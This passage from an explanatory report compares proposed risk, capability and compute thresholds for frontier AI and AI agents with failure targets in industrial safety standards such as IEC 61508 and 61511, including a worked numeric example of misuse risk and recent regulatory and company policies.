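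A universal scale may not be necessary. As an alternative, Dalrymple and colleagues cite the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf's approach of defining harm for each context. An AI agent that issues refunds could have one limit for money wrongly paid and another for private data revealed. IEC standards already work this way, since each safety function has its own hazard and target. This approach suits agents with a defined job, but the developer of a general model does not know every job its customers will give it.

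### Risk thresholds for the most capable models

Before any customer deploys an agent, companies that develop the most capable general models, often called frontier AI, must decide whether to release the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of limit that could guide this decision. A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model, a capability threshold is based on what the model can do, and a risk threshold sets the highest acceptable likelihood of a given harm.

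Aviation and nuclear power have risk thresholds. American aviation guidance, for example, limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues argue that similar limits for AI would focus companies on harm to society and let them compare different dangers. A limit set in advance would also make it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable.

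An invented example shows how a risk threshold could determine a capability threshold. Suppose ten groups a year would try to misuse a model for a biological attack, and society tolerates an added 0.00001 successful attacks a year. If the model raises each group's chance of success by one in a million, it just meets the limit without safeguards. A more capable model would need them. If it raised the chance by one in 1,000, the safeguards could fail for at most

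0.00001 / (10 × 0.001) = 0.001

of the groups. This is the method that gave the vessel's trip its required PFD, and it has the same weakness in a more severe form. No record shows how many groups would try, no practical test can detect an increase of one in a million, and a group that fails once can try again in a different way. The 15 studies of fuel tanks differed by a factor of about 1,000 on a much more familiar hazard.

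Koessler and colleagues accept that AI risk estimates are still highly unreliable, and that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds until estimates improve. This caution is justified, but it leaves a company free to proceed when its estimated risk exceeds the threshold. IEC 61511 is stricter, since a trip whose calculated PFD exceeds its target fails the requirement. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits, which would answer the old objection that ICI chose the level of risk it imposed on others.

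Existing rules and company policies mostly use measures other than the probability of harm. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is easy to check but works only as a first filter. The EU's code of practice for such models adds risk-management duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Commitment 8 of the code requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking systemic risks, and to provide enough staff, money and computing power. These duties resemble the management requirements of IEC 61508 more than its failure targets.

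In 2024, the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tied safety measures to a model's capability level. Dalrymple and colleagues compare Anthropic's AI Safety Levels with SILs, but the levels they describe classify how dangerous a model could be, while a SIL limits how often a protective function may fail. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at its "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. That level identifies a hazard that needs strong protection, but it sets no limit on how often the protection may fail.

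Numeric limits are easier to set for an agent with a defined job. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing an agent repeatedly against minimum results that people set beforehand. It keeps separate scores for measures such as rule compliance, blocked actions and time to reach safety, so that a good score on one cannot hide a bad score on another. A bank could combine these minimums with a guard of known PFD and a limit on blocked attempts, and change the agent's authority when any of these requirements is no longer met.
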